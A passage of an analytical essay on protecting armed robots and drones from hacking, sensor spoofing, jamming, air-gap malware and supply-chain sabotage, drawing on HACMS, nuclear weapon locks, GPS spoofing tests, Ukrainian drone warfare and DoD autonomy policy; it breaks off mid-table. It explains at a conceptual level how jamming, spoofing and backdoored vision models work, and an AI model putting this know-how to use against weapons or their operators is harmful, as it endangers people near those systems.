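Engineers can isolate the programs from one another. A computer's kernel is the core software that decides what memory and devices each program can use. An ordinary kernel has millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to be sure that it has no errors. A microkernel does only the essential work and can be roughly a thousand times smaller, which is small enough for a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the code meets its specification. If the specification denies the camera program access to the motors, no flaw in the camera program can give it that access.

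DARPA tried this in the 2010s in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme used four hardware platforms, according to *Starting 2017 off strong* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO researchers worked on seL4, the verified microkernel at the centre of the aircraft work. The two aircraft were a small quadcopter that every research team could use and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could access. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter, as *DARPA's HACMS Program* by Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains.

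A red team attacked the aircraft before and after it was rebuilt. According to DARPA, the team quickly got into the original Little Bird's computer system and from there into its flight controls, though Boeing's engineers had been confident that the aircraft was immune. After the rebuilding, the team had six weeks to break in again and failed at every attempt.

In the quadcopter work, conditions favored the attackers, who had the design documents, the source code, the compiled programs and the results of the researchers' own analysis. In August 2015 they also got a foothold inside the machine. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project history by the group behind seL4, mentions a copy of Linux, an ordinary operating system, that the researchers put on the quadcopter's mission computer for the red team to attack. This was a good test of isolation because it assumed that an attacker had already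 broken into one part of the system.

Still, six weeks without a break-in shows only that one capable team could not find a way in during that time. The accounts also come from DARPA and from people who took part, all of whom had reason to present the result favorably. The proofs are stronger evidence than the test, but they cover only the kernel and a few critical components, because nobody could verify all the software on a helicopter. They assume that the processor works as its manual describes, that the start-up code is correct, and that no device can bypass the kernel to write to memory. The specification must also describe what the designers want.

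A verified kernel separates programs except where the designers let them communicate, and a robot's programs have to communicate. If the depot robot's camera software sends the turret software an intruder's position, a hacked camera program can send a false position through the same permitted connection, and the kernel will deliver it. Separation would still give substantial protection by stopping the camera program from replacing the robot's keys or taking over its motors directly, but the turret software would need its own limits on where the turret may point.

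DARPA (2025) says that its tools for this method are publicly available and that parts of the US government and industry have since adopted them. Collins Aerospace (2025), a supplier of aircraft electronics, presents a system that uses seL4 to isolate existing software without changing that software's source code, leaving a single interface open to the outside. Armies with old robots could therefore isolate the software they have instead of rewriting it.

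### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces were closing control channels to weapons long before they had robots. From the early 1960s, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), switches that keep a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Soldiers could then guard a bomb, move it and load it on an aircraft without being able to use it. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes PALs and a second family of devices, which prevents accidents.

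Some early PALs had a single four-digit code, which allows 10,000 possibilities. A thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. A code that short protects a weapon only if guards arrive within the day or the lock stops accepting codes after a few wrong tries. The depot robot's operators face the same choice between a longer secret and a limit on guesses, but an enemy can make those guesses by radio from a distance.

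The accident devices guard against stray electricity, which a lightning strike, a fire or a crushed cable could send to the detonators. Designers block its path with a barrier called a stronglink. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, a 1992 Sandia report, explains that the stronglink opens only for a unique signal, a pattern that conveys the intent to detonate and that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, as a password does, because it only has to be unlike anything that damaged wiring might produce.

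Sandia Lab News (2013) describes a missile warhead with two stronglinks, which an engineer compares to the doors of a vault. Each has its own signal, and one blocks the path electrically and the other magnetically, so a single fault is unlikely to open both. The warhead also has an accelerometer that closes its circuits only if the missile goes through its boost phase, so no signal can close them while the warhead is sitting in a lorry.

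No American nuclear weapon has gone off by accident or without authorization. The locks are only part of the reason, along with guards, procedures and some luck. A nuclear weapon is also easier to lock than a robot like the one at the depot, which gets orders all night. The weapon should do nothing for its whole life and needs very few orders, so its designers can make every order slow and difficult to give.

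Engineers could leave driving and camera commands on the robot's ordinary channel and put a separate barrier in the gun's firing circuit, which would open only with its own key and a long pattern that no software fault is likely to produce. The circuit would stay off on most nights. An intruder who took over the robot's main computer could still drive a heavy vehicle at people, but could not fire its machine gun.

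### An order that passed every check

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel sped past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain out of the water. The Navy said its preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

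David Jeans, reporting for Reuters that August, confirmed the accident but did not mention a mistaken command. A person with direct knowledge told him that software failures and human error together caused it and a later collision in another test, and that onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with the autonomy software. The claim about a mistaken command comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. She writes that an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on the vessel's autonomous mode. Her account fits the Navy's and need not contradict the Reuters report, but only hers identifies a human sender.

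If Manson is right, better cryptography would have made no difference. The sender was presumably authorised, so the order would have carried a valid tag and a fresh counter, and releasing the lock was evidently a permitted command. Better cryptography would not stop a malicious order from an authorised person either.

The software then made things worse by following its rule for autonomous mode, which was to keep the vessel 80 metres away from every other object, even though the vessel was tied to the towboat. The vessel sped up, slowed down and swerved across the towboat's path. Harmon and Gage had described this kind of failure, in a robot that works exactly as designed, in 1984.

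According to Isegoria's extract, the boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode. The button works roughly like the accelerometer in a warhead, because a message alone is no longer enough and something must also happen at the machine itself. A similar rule could keep the depot robot's gun locked while the robot is in the shed or has a maintenance hatch open, whatever the guardhouse sends. Each such rule needs a working switch or sensor, and a crew that doesn't tape the switch down because it is in the way.

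The towboat's captain could see exactly what was going wrong but could not take control of the vessel. A channel that accepts orders only from authorised senders shuts out bystanders as well as enemies, including the captain who was towing the vessel. A stop signal that worked from any nearby boat might have prevented him from ending up in the water.

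## What can reach a robot that is not on a network?

An air gap blocks attacks that come through a network. An enemy can still reach the robot through its sensors, its maintenance port, or the supply chain that delivered its parts and software. These attacks don't require forging an order, so the tags and counters on the control channel don't stop them.

### Changing the robot's picture of the world

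Gage treated a robot's goals and its world model as separate targets, and isolation protects the goals much better than the world model. To change the depot robot's goals, an enemy must get an order or new software into it, which the closed control channel and locked maintenance port make harder. To change its world model, the enemy only has to alter the robot's surroundings, and a dummy in uniform beside the fence might be enough. The robot would then do the wrong thing even though its orders were genuine and its software was approved.

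Gage thought corrupted world models needed more research than any other threat to a robot's internal state, because people combined data from several senses far better than the machines of 1985 did. Machines have improved a great deal since then. He also argued that a determined enemy can always put something in the robot's surroundings that its designers did not foresee, and this argument holds up better today.

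He also distinguished jamming a sensor from spoofing it. A robot with a jammed sensor can detect that information is missing, even if it can't identify the cause, and it can slow down or alert the guardhouse. A spoofed sensor delivers plausible data, so the robot carries on. Decoys spoof a camera by showing it a target that isn't there, while paint can make a real target look like something else. False satellite navigation signals corrupt the robot's estimate of its own position, so it may carry out an order in the wrong place.

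### False positions

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team tested false GPS signals on a drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, about five feet long and similar to the drones that police forces used. It was hovering about 60 feet up and about 620 metres from the transmitter. The team briefly controlled its movement in all three dimensions and, in the last three runs, forced it sharply downward. A safety pilot stood by in case it drifted out of control. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first successful demonstration of its kind.

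The test used only civilian GPS. Military receivers use encrypted signals, which Shepard and colleagues say would be incredibly difficult to imitate. The team also found it hard to control a drone precisely, though not to make one crash. They recommended that civilian drones above 18 pounds carry navigation equipment that resists spoofing. The rule would not have covered the drone in their test, which weighed 10 pounds.

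Six months earlier, Iran had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA used for surveillance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports an anonymous Iranian engineer's claim that specialists cut the drone's link to its operators and then fed it a false position, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. A senior American official called the claim "ludicrous" in Fox News's *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*, and US officials blamed a malfunction.

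Most of the experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* also thought that a fault and a rough landing were more likely. They doubted that Iran could find a stealth aircraft, let alone imitate its encrypted signals. Shepard and colleagues also call the Iranian claims highly questionable. Yet a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", and anyone who favours a malfunction has to explain why the aircraft was largely intact. Iran hid the undercarriage behind banners when it showed the drone on television, which fits a rough landing, though the engineer blamed the damage on a small error in altitude. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

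Some experts speculated that the drone might have switched to civilian GPS after losing the military signals. Whether or not this happened in Iran, the possibility matters to designers because a robot that can switch to a weaker backup sensor is only as secure as that backup.

There is far more evidence from 2026, but it is hardly easier to interpret. In March, Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian ports entered all three Baltic states within about 48 hours (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). One carrying explosives hit the chimney of a power station in Estonia. In May, another struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and a Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). One night in November, at least four more strayed into Baltic airspace, and authorities told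 people to seek shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). Estonia's defence minister has counted 39 entries into his country's airspace on 12 days (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026).

Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects the drones on purpose, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Military Times found this unclear in March. Russia might only be disrupting satellite navigation around its ports, causing some drones to stray across the border. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far enough for small navigation errors to add up, and the Estonian minister lists route-setting mistakes as another possible cause. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security analyst,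 told Anadolu in *Дроны на чужом небе* (2026) that the electronic warfare explanation was technically plausible, but that such cases were relatively rare given the scale of Ukraine's strikes. The incidents are therefore fair evidence that drones can lose their way under electronic attack, but weak evidence that anyone can choose where they end up.

### Stripes and mannequins

A drone that navigates and finds targets by camera depends less on satellites. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), citing claims by Russian military bloggers, reports that the American-made Hornet-2, which Ukraine uses, can identify targets by itself and resist electronic warfare. Russian troops have responded by placing the mannequins in view of the drones' cameras.

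In 2026 the Russians began painting military trucks with vivid stripes, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. A vision model learns from many labelled pictures which colours, textures and shapes go with each label, and a striped truck looks unlike the trucks in those pictures. Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas test, told RFE/RL that a person would easily see through the disguise, but engineers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, and a truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

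By November, Russian troops were also placing uniformed mannequins beside dummy machine guns along supply roads. UNN reports that there are no reliable data on whether this works, and the case for the stripes rests on expert opinion rather than measurements.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, says that a person always authorises strikes. If so, the stripes may hide a truck from the software that searches for targets, but a mannequin also has to fool a person watching the video. The operator's video link therefore helps defend against some kinds of deception, and a fully isolated robot would not have it.

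Retraining is also risky because the enemy chooses the paint on its trucks and so partly determines the next set of training pictures. If engineers train the model to accept almost any pattern on a truck, it may start to pick out civilian trucks as targets, and the attacks along these roads already take place among civilian traffic.

### More than one sensor

Gage's main remedy was to give the robot as many independent sources of information as possible. A flat picture of a soldier may mislead a camera, for example, but a range finder pointed at the same spot will measure a flat surface. The software also has to check whether the sensors disagree. The Texas team's drone had an altimeter that the false signals did not affect, but it still went down because its software also used satellite data to estimate its height.

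Designers also have to decide what the robot should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose the depot robot has a camera and a heat sensor, and an enemy's tricks mislead each of them 10% of the time, independently. If the robot registers a person only when both sensors detect one, a decoy succeeds 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), but a disguised intruder gets past 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If one sensor is enough, decoys succeed 19% of the time and intruders 1%. It would make sense for the robot to alert the guardhouse when either sensor detects a person, but to allow the gun to aim only when both do. The real figures would be worse if a good dummy could mislead both sensors at once.

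Gage also suggested comparing what several robots see from different places, but this is impossible if isolation removes the links between the robots. He proposed making a robot's behaviour partly random, so that an enemy could not work out exactly what it can detect, but this would make it harder for the robot's own testers to tell whether it was working properly.

### Drives that cross the gap

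Maintenance crews carry data across air gaps as part of their job, because a machine without a network connection still needs maps and new software. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), a Pentagon news report, describes how carrying data this way led to a breach in 2008, when someone at a base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn called it the most significant breach ever of US military computers. In a talk summarised by CHDS, a homeland security centre at the Naval Postgraduate School, Lynn said that the drive had carried data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, the department had not thought that anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

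The malware, agent.btz, was a worm that copied itself between drives and computers. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. The head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and, after more than a month, still had no answer. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted it, and the security firm Symantec had rated this family of worms "Very Low" risk. If those officers are right, the case for relying on an air gap looks weaker, because an ordinary worm crossed one without a spy agency behind it.

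The gap still helped protect secrets. The military's secret networks had only very limited connections to the public internet, so the worm had little chance of sending anything out. A gap would do less for a robot, because hostile code in the depot robot could turn the turret the wrong way without sending any data out.

In September 2011, malware turned up at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where pilots remotely fly Predator and Reaper drones over other countries. Crews there used removable drives to load map updates and move mission videos between computers, according to *Virus hits US drone fleet* (2011), a news report based on Wired's account. That account, *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, 2011), described software that recorded pilots' keystrokes and infected both classified and unclassified machines. One of Shachtman's sources said the malware kept coming back after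 they wiped it.

The Air Force disputed much of this. Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) said that the malware stole login details but did not record keystrokes, and was not designed to transmit video or damage files. It had infected a stand-alone mission-support network of Windows computers, which were part of the ground control system but separate from the flight controls, and pilots could fly the aircraft safely throughout. The statement also said that the 24th Air Force, which defends the service's networks, had detected the malware on 15 September and told the base. But a source in Shachtman's *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (2011) said that the 24th had learned about it from the press.

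The Air Force had an obvious interest in playing the infection down, but Shachtman did not report any sign of damage to the drones' systems either. The barrier between the support computers and the flight controls seems to have held. The malware still reached a stand-alone network, and the Air Force found it on drives it had approved for moving data.

The depot robot's mechanics would probably plug the same laptop and test equipment into both robots, so malware could travel from one to the other even without a peer link. Rules about what people may plug in are only partly effective. The Pentagon banned flash drives from November 2008 to February 2010 and then allowed limited use, but F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) reported that many people were still connecting unauthorised devices. A first offence there meant repeating an online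 course, and a second meant two weeks without a computer account. A port that physically accepts only the robot's own test equipment would depend less on people following rules.

### Faults built in before delivery

Outside suppliers made the depot robot's camera, wrote some of its software and took some of the pictures that trained its vision model. Somebody at any of these suppliers could add a hostile function before the robot arrives. Gage warned about Trojan horses, hostile code hidden inside software that otherwise works. He thought that only very careful analysis at several levels would find a well-made one, because a robot's internal states are hard for an outsider to follow.

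Many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that U.S. dependence on them could give China the means to spy and carry out sabotage inside the country. An army that buys commercial parts takes on some of the same risk.

Without a network, nobody can activate a hidden function over the internet, and the function can't easily send out what it collects. But it could still respond to a date, a position or something in front of the camera. A vision model, for example, might recognise people correctly in ordinary scenes but miss anyone wearing a particular pattern. Whoever supplied or labelled the training pictures could have caused this without touching the robot's code. Inspecting the finished model is unlikely to reveal the behaviour, because it is spread over a very large number of learned parameters.

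Testing catches common faults much more reliably than hidden ones. The formula for attacks on a whole fleet also applies here, with test images in place of robots. With 10,000 random test images, a fault that affects one image in 1,000 will almost certainly show up. If the pattern that triggers a hidden behaviour occurs by chance in one image in a million, the same test has about a 1% chance of finding it. Testers would need about three million images for a 95% chance. An attacker can also choose a pattern that never occurs by chance, and no number of ordinary images will reveal the behaviour.

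The army can still make sabotage harder. It can check that the software on each robot is identical to the version its testers examined, so that nobody can swap it afterwards. It can train its own vision model on pictures it has inspected, or buy a second model from an unrelated supplier and investigate every case where the two disagree. A verified kernel like the one in the HACMS helicopter can prevent a bad camera program from controlling the motors. None of this guarantees that the model is free of sabotage, so the gun also needs mechanical limits that no software can change.

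### How fast can a fleet update by cable?

RAND's rule that robots should get updates only at wired stations may prevent an army at war from updating them fast enough to keep up with the enemy's changes.

It isn't clear how often Ukraine changes its drones' software or vision models. A spokesperson for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces are continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but declined to give details. The paint gives a rough idea of the pace. The swirling pattern seems to have followed the first stripes within days or weeks, so retraining a model once a year would be too slow.

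Suppose an army has 1,000 robots like the one at the depot, and each needs 20 minutes on a cable. Updating the whole fleet once takes about 333 station-hours. The table gives the fewest stations that could do this at different intervals. The average wait assumes that the fix is ready at the start of the interval, the stations run day and night, and the robots come in evenly throughout it.

| Update interval | Stations running day and night | Stations running 8 hours a day | Average wait for a fix |
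|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 2 | 15 days |
| 7 days | 2 | 6 | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 14 | 42 | 12 hours |

The number of stations is manageable even for daily updates, so travel time matters more. If each robot drives an hour each way to a station, it is off duty for 140 minutes per update. With weekly updates, that is like permanently losing about 14 of the 1,000 robots, and with daily updates about 97. The depot robot loses almost none of this time because it parks beside its charger every morning.

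An attack drone that flies only once suits the rule even better, because its crew can load the newest model by cable just before launch. But if the crew receives the model over the internet or on a flash drive, the cable secures only the final transfer to the drone.

The delay from updating robots by cable also matters less if testing takes a long time. The Pentagon's directive calls for retesting after changes. If retesting takes 10 days, a weekly cable schedule raises the average wait from 10 days to 13.5. An army that needs updates sooner may save more time by testing faster than by sending them over the radio.

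### Late repairs or hostile updates

Delaying a fix leaves robots with a weakness that the enemy already knows about, but a wireless update channel could let an enemy change many robots at once. A calculation with invented numbers shows how an army might compare the two risks.

Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and the enemy finds 50 new weaknesses a year, one after another. A robot without the latest fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost each day. With weekly cable updates, a robot waits an average of 3.5 days for each fix, or 175 days a year. The army would lose about 17 or 18 robots a year because of late fixes. Wireless updates could save nearly all of them, but the army could lose the whole fleet to one hostile update. If the chance of that is more than about 1.75% a year, the cable is the better choice.

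With daily updates, the total wait falls to 25 days a year, and this threshold drops to 0.25%. It falls further if a robot that shoots at its own side counts as worse than one that is destroyed. Wireless updates therefore offer little for robots that return to base every night. The case for them is stronger for robots that stay out for weeks, if they have a link that can carry the update.

The malware at Creech is evidence against the calculation's assumption that the cable is perfectly safe. If one central computer supplies the files for every station, an enemy who gets into it can also reach the whole fleet. But the robots would plug in one after another over several days, so the crews might notice a problem before the last robots were connected.

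### Signed, staged and reversible updates

Digital signatures work for updates as they do for orders, whether the file arrives by cable or radio. The developer signs the file with a private key, and the robot checks the signature before installing it. If malware on a mechanic's laptop has altered the file, the robot rejects it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the file, but not that the file is safe. A developer may unknowingly sign a file that contains a supplier's Trojan horse, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. The army could require signatures from two separate offices and keep both signing computers off the network, but moving files on and off those computers would carry the same risks as it does with any other air gap.

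Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The army might install it on 10 robots, wait two days, then move on to 100 and finally to the rest. If a fault has a 5% chance of showing up on any one robot in a day, there is about a 64% chance that it will appear in the first group. If the daily chance is only 1%, that falls to about 18%, but rises to about 87% with 100 robots over two days. Staging helps much less against a hidden function that waits for a date or a signal, because every robot may behave perfectly until then.

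The crew needs a way to recover from a bad update, so the robot can keep the previous version in a separate part of its memory and return to it if the new one fails its start-up tests. But old versions carry genuine signatures, and an enemy with access to the port could install one that has a known weakness, so robots usually need to refuse older software. One compromise is to let the robot go back a single version, and to require a fresh signed permission if the new software has already passed its tests. Going back also brings back old problems, such as a vision model that cannot recognise striped trucks.

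The crew may not need to install anything to deal with an urgent fault between updates. The depot robot's list of permitted commands could include one that switches off automatic tracking, which the operator could send over the ordinary control channel within seconds. An enemy with the right key could also send this command, but it would only reduce what the robot does.

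## What does a robot do when its operator cannot reach it?

A command to stop or to switch off automatic tracking helps only if the robot receives it. The radio that carries these commands might also let an intruder in. Removing it protects the robot from forged messages but also prevents the operator from correcting the robot. Without a link, the robot must either do nothing or act on its own.

Operators may cut the link on purpose, perhaps because somebody has stolen a key or because the enemy is using the transmissions to locate the guardhouse. An enemy can jam it, and a hill, a broken aerial or a flat battery can cut it by accident. The robot usually can't tell these causes apart, because it detects only that messages have stopped arriving.

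### How jamming works

A jammer doesn't need to break the encryption or guess a tag. It transmits noise on the frequency that the robot listens to, and it succeeds if the noise at the robot's receiver is strong enough compared with the order. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance. With similar antennas, the ratio of noise to signal is

J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

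where P_j and P_s are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the robot.

An attack drone tends to lose its link near the target, because that is where the enemy puts the jammers. Suppose the drone is 10 km from its operator and 2 km from a jammer, and the operator and jammer both transmit at 1 watt. At the drone, the jammer's noise is 25 times as strong as the operator's order. The depot robot is only 200 metres from its guardhouse. If the guards can keep a jammer of the same power 2 km from the robot, the order is 100 times as strong as the noise.

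Radios can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies in a sequence that only the operator and the robot know. With 100 frequencies, a jammer that can't predict the next one has to spread its power over all of them, and the ratio of 25 falls to 0.25. The enemy can restore the ratio to 25 with a 100-watt jammer, which fits easily on a lorry. A stop order survives jamming better than video because it is only a few bytes long, so the radio can send it slowly and repeat it. Designers could therefore give the stop order its own slow signal, which might still get through after the operator has lost the video.

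### Six ways to behave without a link

A robot's lost-link behaviour is what its designers have programmed it to do when the control channel fails. An enemy can trigger it by jamming the channel, without a cryptographic key, so it is in effect an order that the robot will accept from anyone with a jammer. Designers need to consider what each behaviour does when the link fails by accident and what an enemy gains by triggering it at a chosen time.

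In the table, "stop" means the machine shuts down until a crew collects it, and "wait" means it stays where it is, with its weapon locked, until the link comes back.

| Behaviour | Depot robot: harm after an accident | Depot robot: enemy's gain from jamming | Armed drone: harm after an accident | Armed drone: enemy's gain from jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Gap in the patrol; may block a road | An unguarded stretch of fence | Lands or crashes on whatever is below | A drone to capture and study |
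| Return | May hit someone on the way back | An empty fence for as long as the jamming lasts | Brings a live warhead back to its own troops | The attack fails, and the drone's course points to its base |
| Wait | Short gap in the patrol | A robot that watches but cannot shoot | Circles until its battery runs out | Time to move the target or shoot the drone down |
| Finish an approved attack | Shoots an intruder who has just surrendered | Little, unless a guard steps into the line of fire | Hits a target that civilians have since approached | Little, unless a decoy can draw the drone away |
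| Search for new targets | Shoots a guard or a cook | Can lure the robot into firing on its own side | May attack civilians anywhere within range | Can steer the attack with decoys |
| Self-destruct | An explosion beside an ammunition store | Destroys a robot with a cheap transmitter | Debris falls on people below | Destroys a drone each time |

For the depot robot, waiting with the gun locked is probably best. People are close by, so the guards can treat the loss of contact as an alarm and send someone to the fence. The armed drone has no equally good option. Returning makes sense early in the flight, but finishing the attack makes more sense in the last few seconds, so its designers might make its behaviour depend on how far the attack has gone.

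To return, the robot must also know where it is, and an enemy who jams the control channel will probably interfere with satellite navigation too. In the Iranian engineer's disputed account of the RQ-170 capture, Iran did both.

Designers also have to decide what a robot does when contact returns. A drone that resumes an attack after 20 minutes without contact is acting on an old decision, so it should need a new order first.

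### Two aircraft that kept flying

In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Crews fly these drones by satellite link. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so the Air Force sent a crewed jet to shoot it down over a remote area.

In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to its base, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before they regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

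Two cases don't show how often this happens. But lost-link behaviour depends on software that seldom runs in normal service, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for a long time. The Air Force could still stop the Reaper without using its radio by sending a jet, but that is expensive. At the depot, the guards could use the stop switch on the hull if they were willing to approach an armed robot that had stopped responding.

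### The clause that disappeared

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or became degraded, such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, the depot robot could have kept firing at an intruder the operator had selected, but it could not have chosen a second target itself.

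The 2023 version omits this clause, but its definitions preserve most of the effect. The U.S. Department of Defense would class a weapon as autonomous if it had a mode for picking new targets when the link fails, which generally means senior review. However, the explicit instruction to design for a lost link is gone. A definition based on what a weapon is intended to do is less useful to a tester who wants to know what it will actually do when the link fails.

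In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) went through the new text paragraph by paragraph but did not mention the omission. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and said he would comment only on the most significant changes, so he may have thought the clause was redundant.

Neither version applies this rule to autonomous weapons. Such a weapon selects its own targets after activation whether or not the link works, so banning this during an outage would make it semi-autonomous until the link returned. The 2023 directive instead requires it to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get further input from an operator. With the link down, it can only break off. The area limit was new in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.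 But the directive sets no numerical limits, so a commander could intend an attack to last six hours and cover a whole valley.

The 2023 text also defines a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a certain model. An operator can therefore send a semi-autonomous drone after one convoy and let it finish the attack without a link, as long as it doesn't move on to similar vehicles elsewhere.

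Another change makes supervision depend more on the link. In 2012, a supervised weapon was exempt from senior review only if it defended a base or vehicle with people in it. Scharre explains that people beside the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, the exemption has also covered weapons that defend a base from somewhere else or defend other uncrewed vehicles. If the enemy jams the link to one of these weapons, there may be nobody near enough to switch it off.

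Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the department for deleting several references to "loss of control". Some of those references concerned losing control to unauthorised parties, and the new text still covers interference by such parties. The deletion of the lost-link clause seems more important for a robot that has merely lost contact with its operator.

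The 2023 wording may not last either. President Trump ordered a rewrite by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials had 90 days to complete it. It is unclear whether the department has finished. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment. He said the existing procedures ensure that weapons operate within a set area and allow for termination, the two protections that matter most once a link has failed.

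### The last kilometre in Ukraine

Jamming has changed how designers in Ukraine and Russia build drones. Electronic warfare began to reduce the effectiveness of drones in 2023, and by 2025 both sides were racing to develop autonomous ones, according to a timeline in Euromaidan Press. Designers can use fibre-optic control to keep the link working, or add onboard guidance so that the drone can operate without it.

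With onboard guidance, a pilot typically flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the target in the camera picture and steers the drone towards it, so jamming near the target no longer stops the attack. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, these systems cover the final 100 to 1,000 metres.

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone succeeds or fails independently, an army needs 1/p drones on average for one successful strike, where p is the success rate. That is five to ten drones at 10–20% and fewer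 than two at 70–80%.

These figures are probably rough. Bondar also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold, and a rise to 70% is three- to fourfold only if the drones started near 20%. Such wide, round ranges look more like estimates from people in the field than results from a controlled trial. A fair trial would send the same drones against the same targets under the same jamming, with guidance switched on for half of them. In combat, the best units may get the guided drones first, or pilots may save them for clear weather and easy targets, and either would make the guidance look better than it is.

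However, one Ukrainian source, Makarchuk, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling. That doesn't necessarily contradict Bondar, since the average could fall if most drones still lack guidance and jamming is getting worse. Stepanenko (2025) agreed that AI could help drones get past jamming, but argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a status report from the Institute for the Study of War, that neither side had achieved an AI revolution on the battlefield by June 2025.

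Onboard guidance also makes a drone depend more on its update channel. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on combat data. According to CSIS, recognition software needs continuous updates from real battlefields to stay accurate. A drone that can fly its last kilometre without a radio link may therefore need its model updated more often before take-off.

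Most of this evidence supports letting a drone finish an attack that a person has approved, but it doesn't show that drones can safely search for targets alone. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that Bondar said in early 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence has since called Russia's V2U autonomous. A hit rate for such a weapon would mean little without a count of the wrong targets it hit.

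### Authority that expires

An operator can give a robot permission to use force against a specific target or within a specific area for a limited time. When the time runs out, the robot locks its weapon unless the operator has renewed the permission. The lock needs no signal from the operator, so it still works when communications are jammed.

For a drone that flies at speed v for a time t, the furthest it can get in a straight line is vt, and the area within reach is

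A = π(vt)²

At 20 metres per second, the drone can fly 12 km in ten minutes, so it can reach any point in an area of about 452 km². In one minute it can fly 1.2 km and reach about 4.5 km². The area grows with the square of the time, so a time limit one-tenth as long reduces the area by a factor of 100.

A drone that is allowed to finish an attack it has already begun can go beyond this circle. The table's last column adds one kilometre for the final approach, the average distance at which Ukrainian software recognises targets in combat, according to CSIS.

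| Permission lasts | Furthest distance | Area within reach | Area with a final approach of 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
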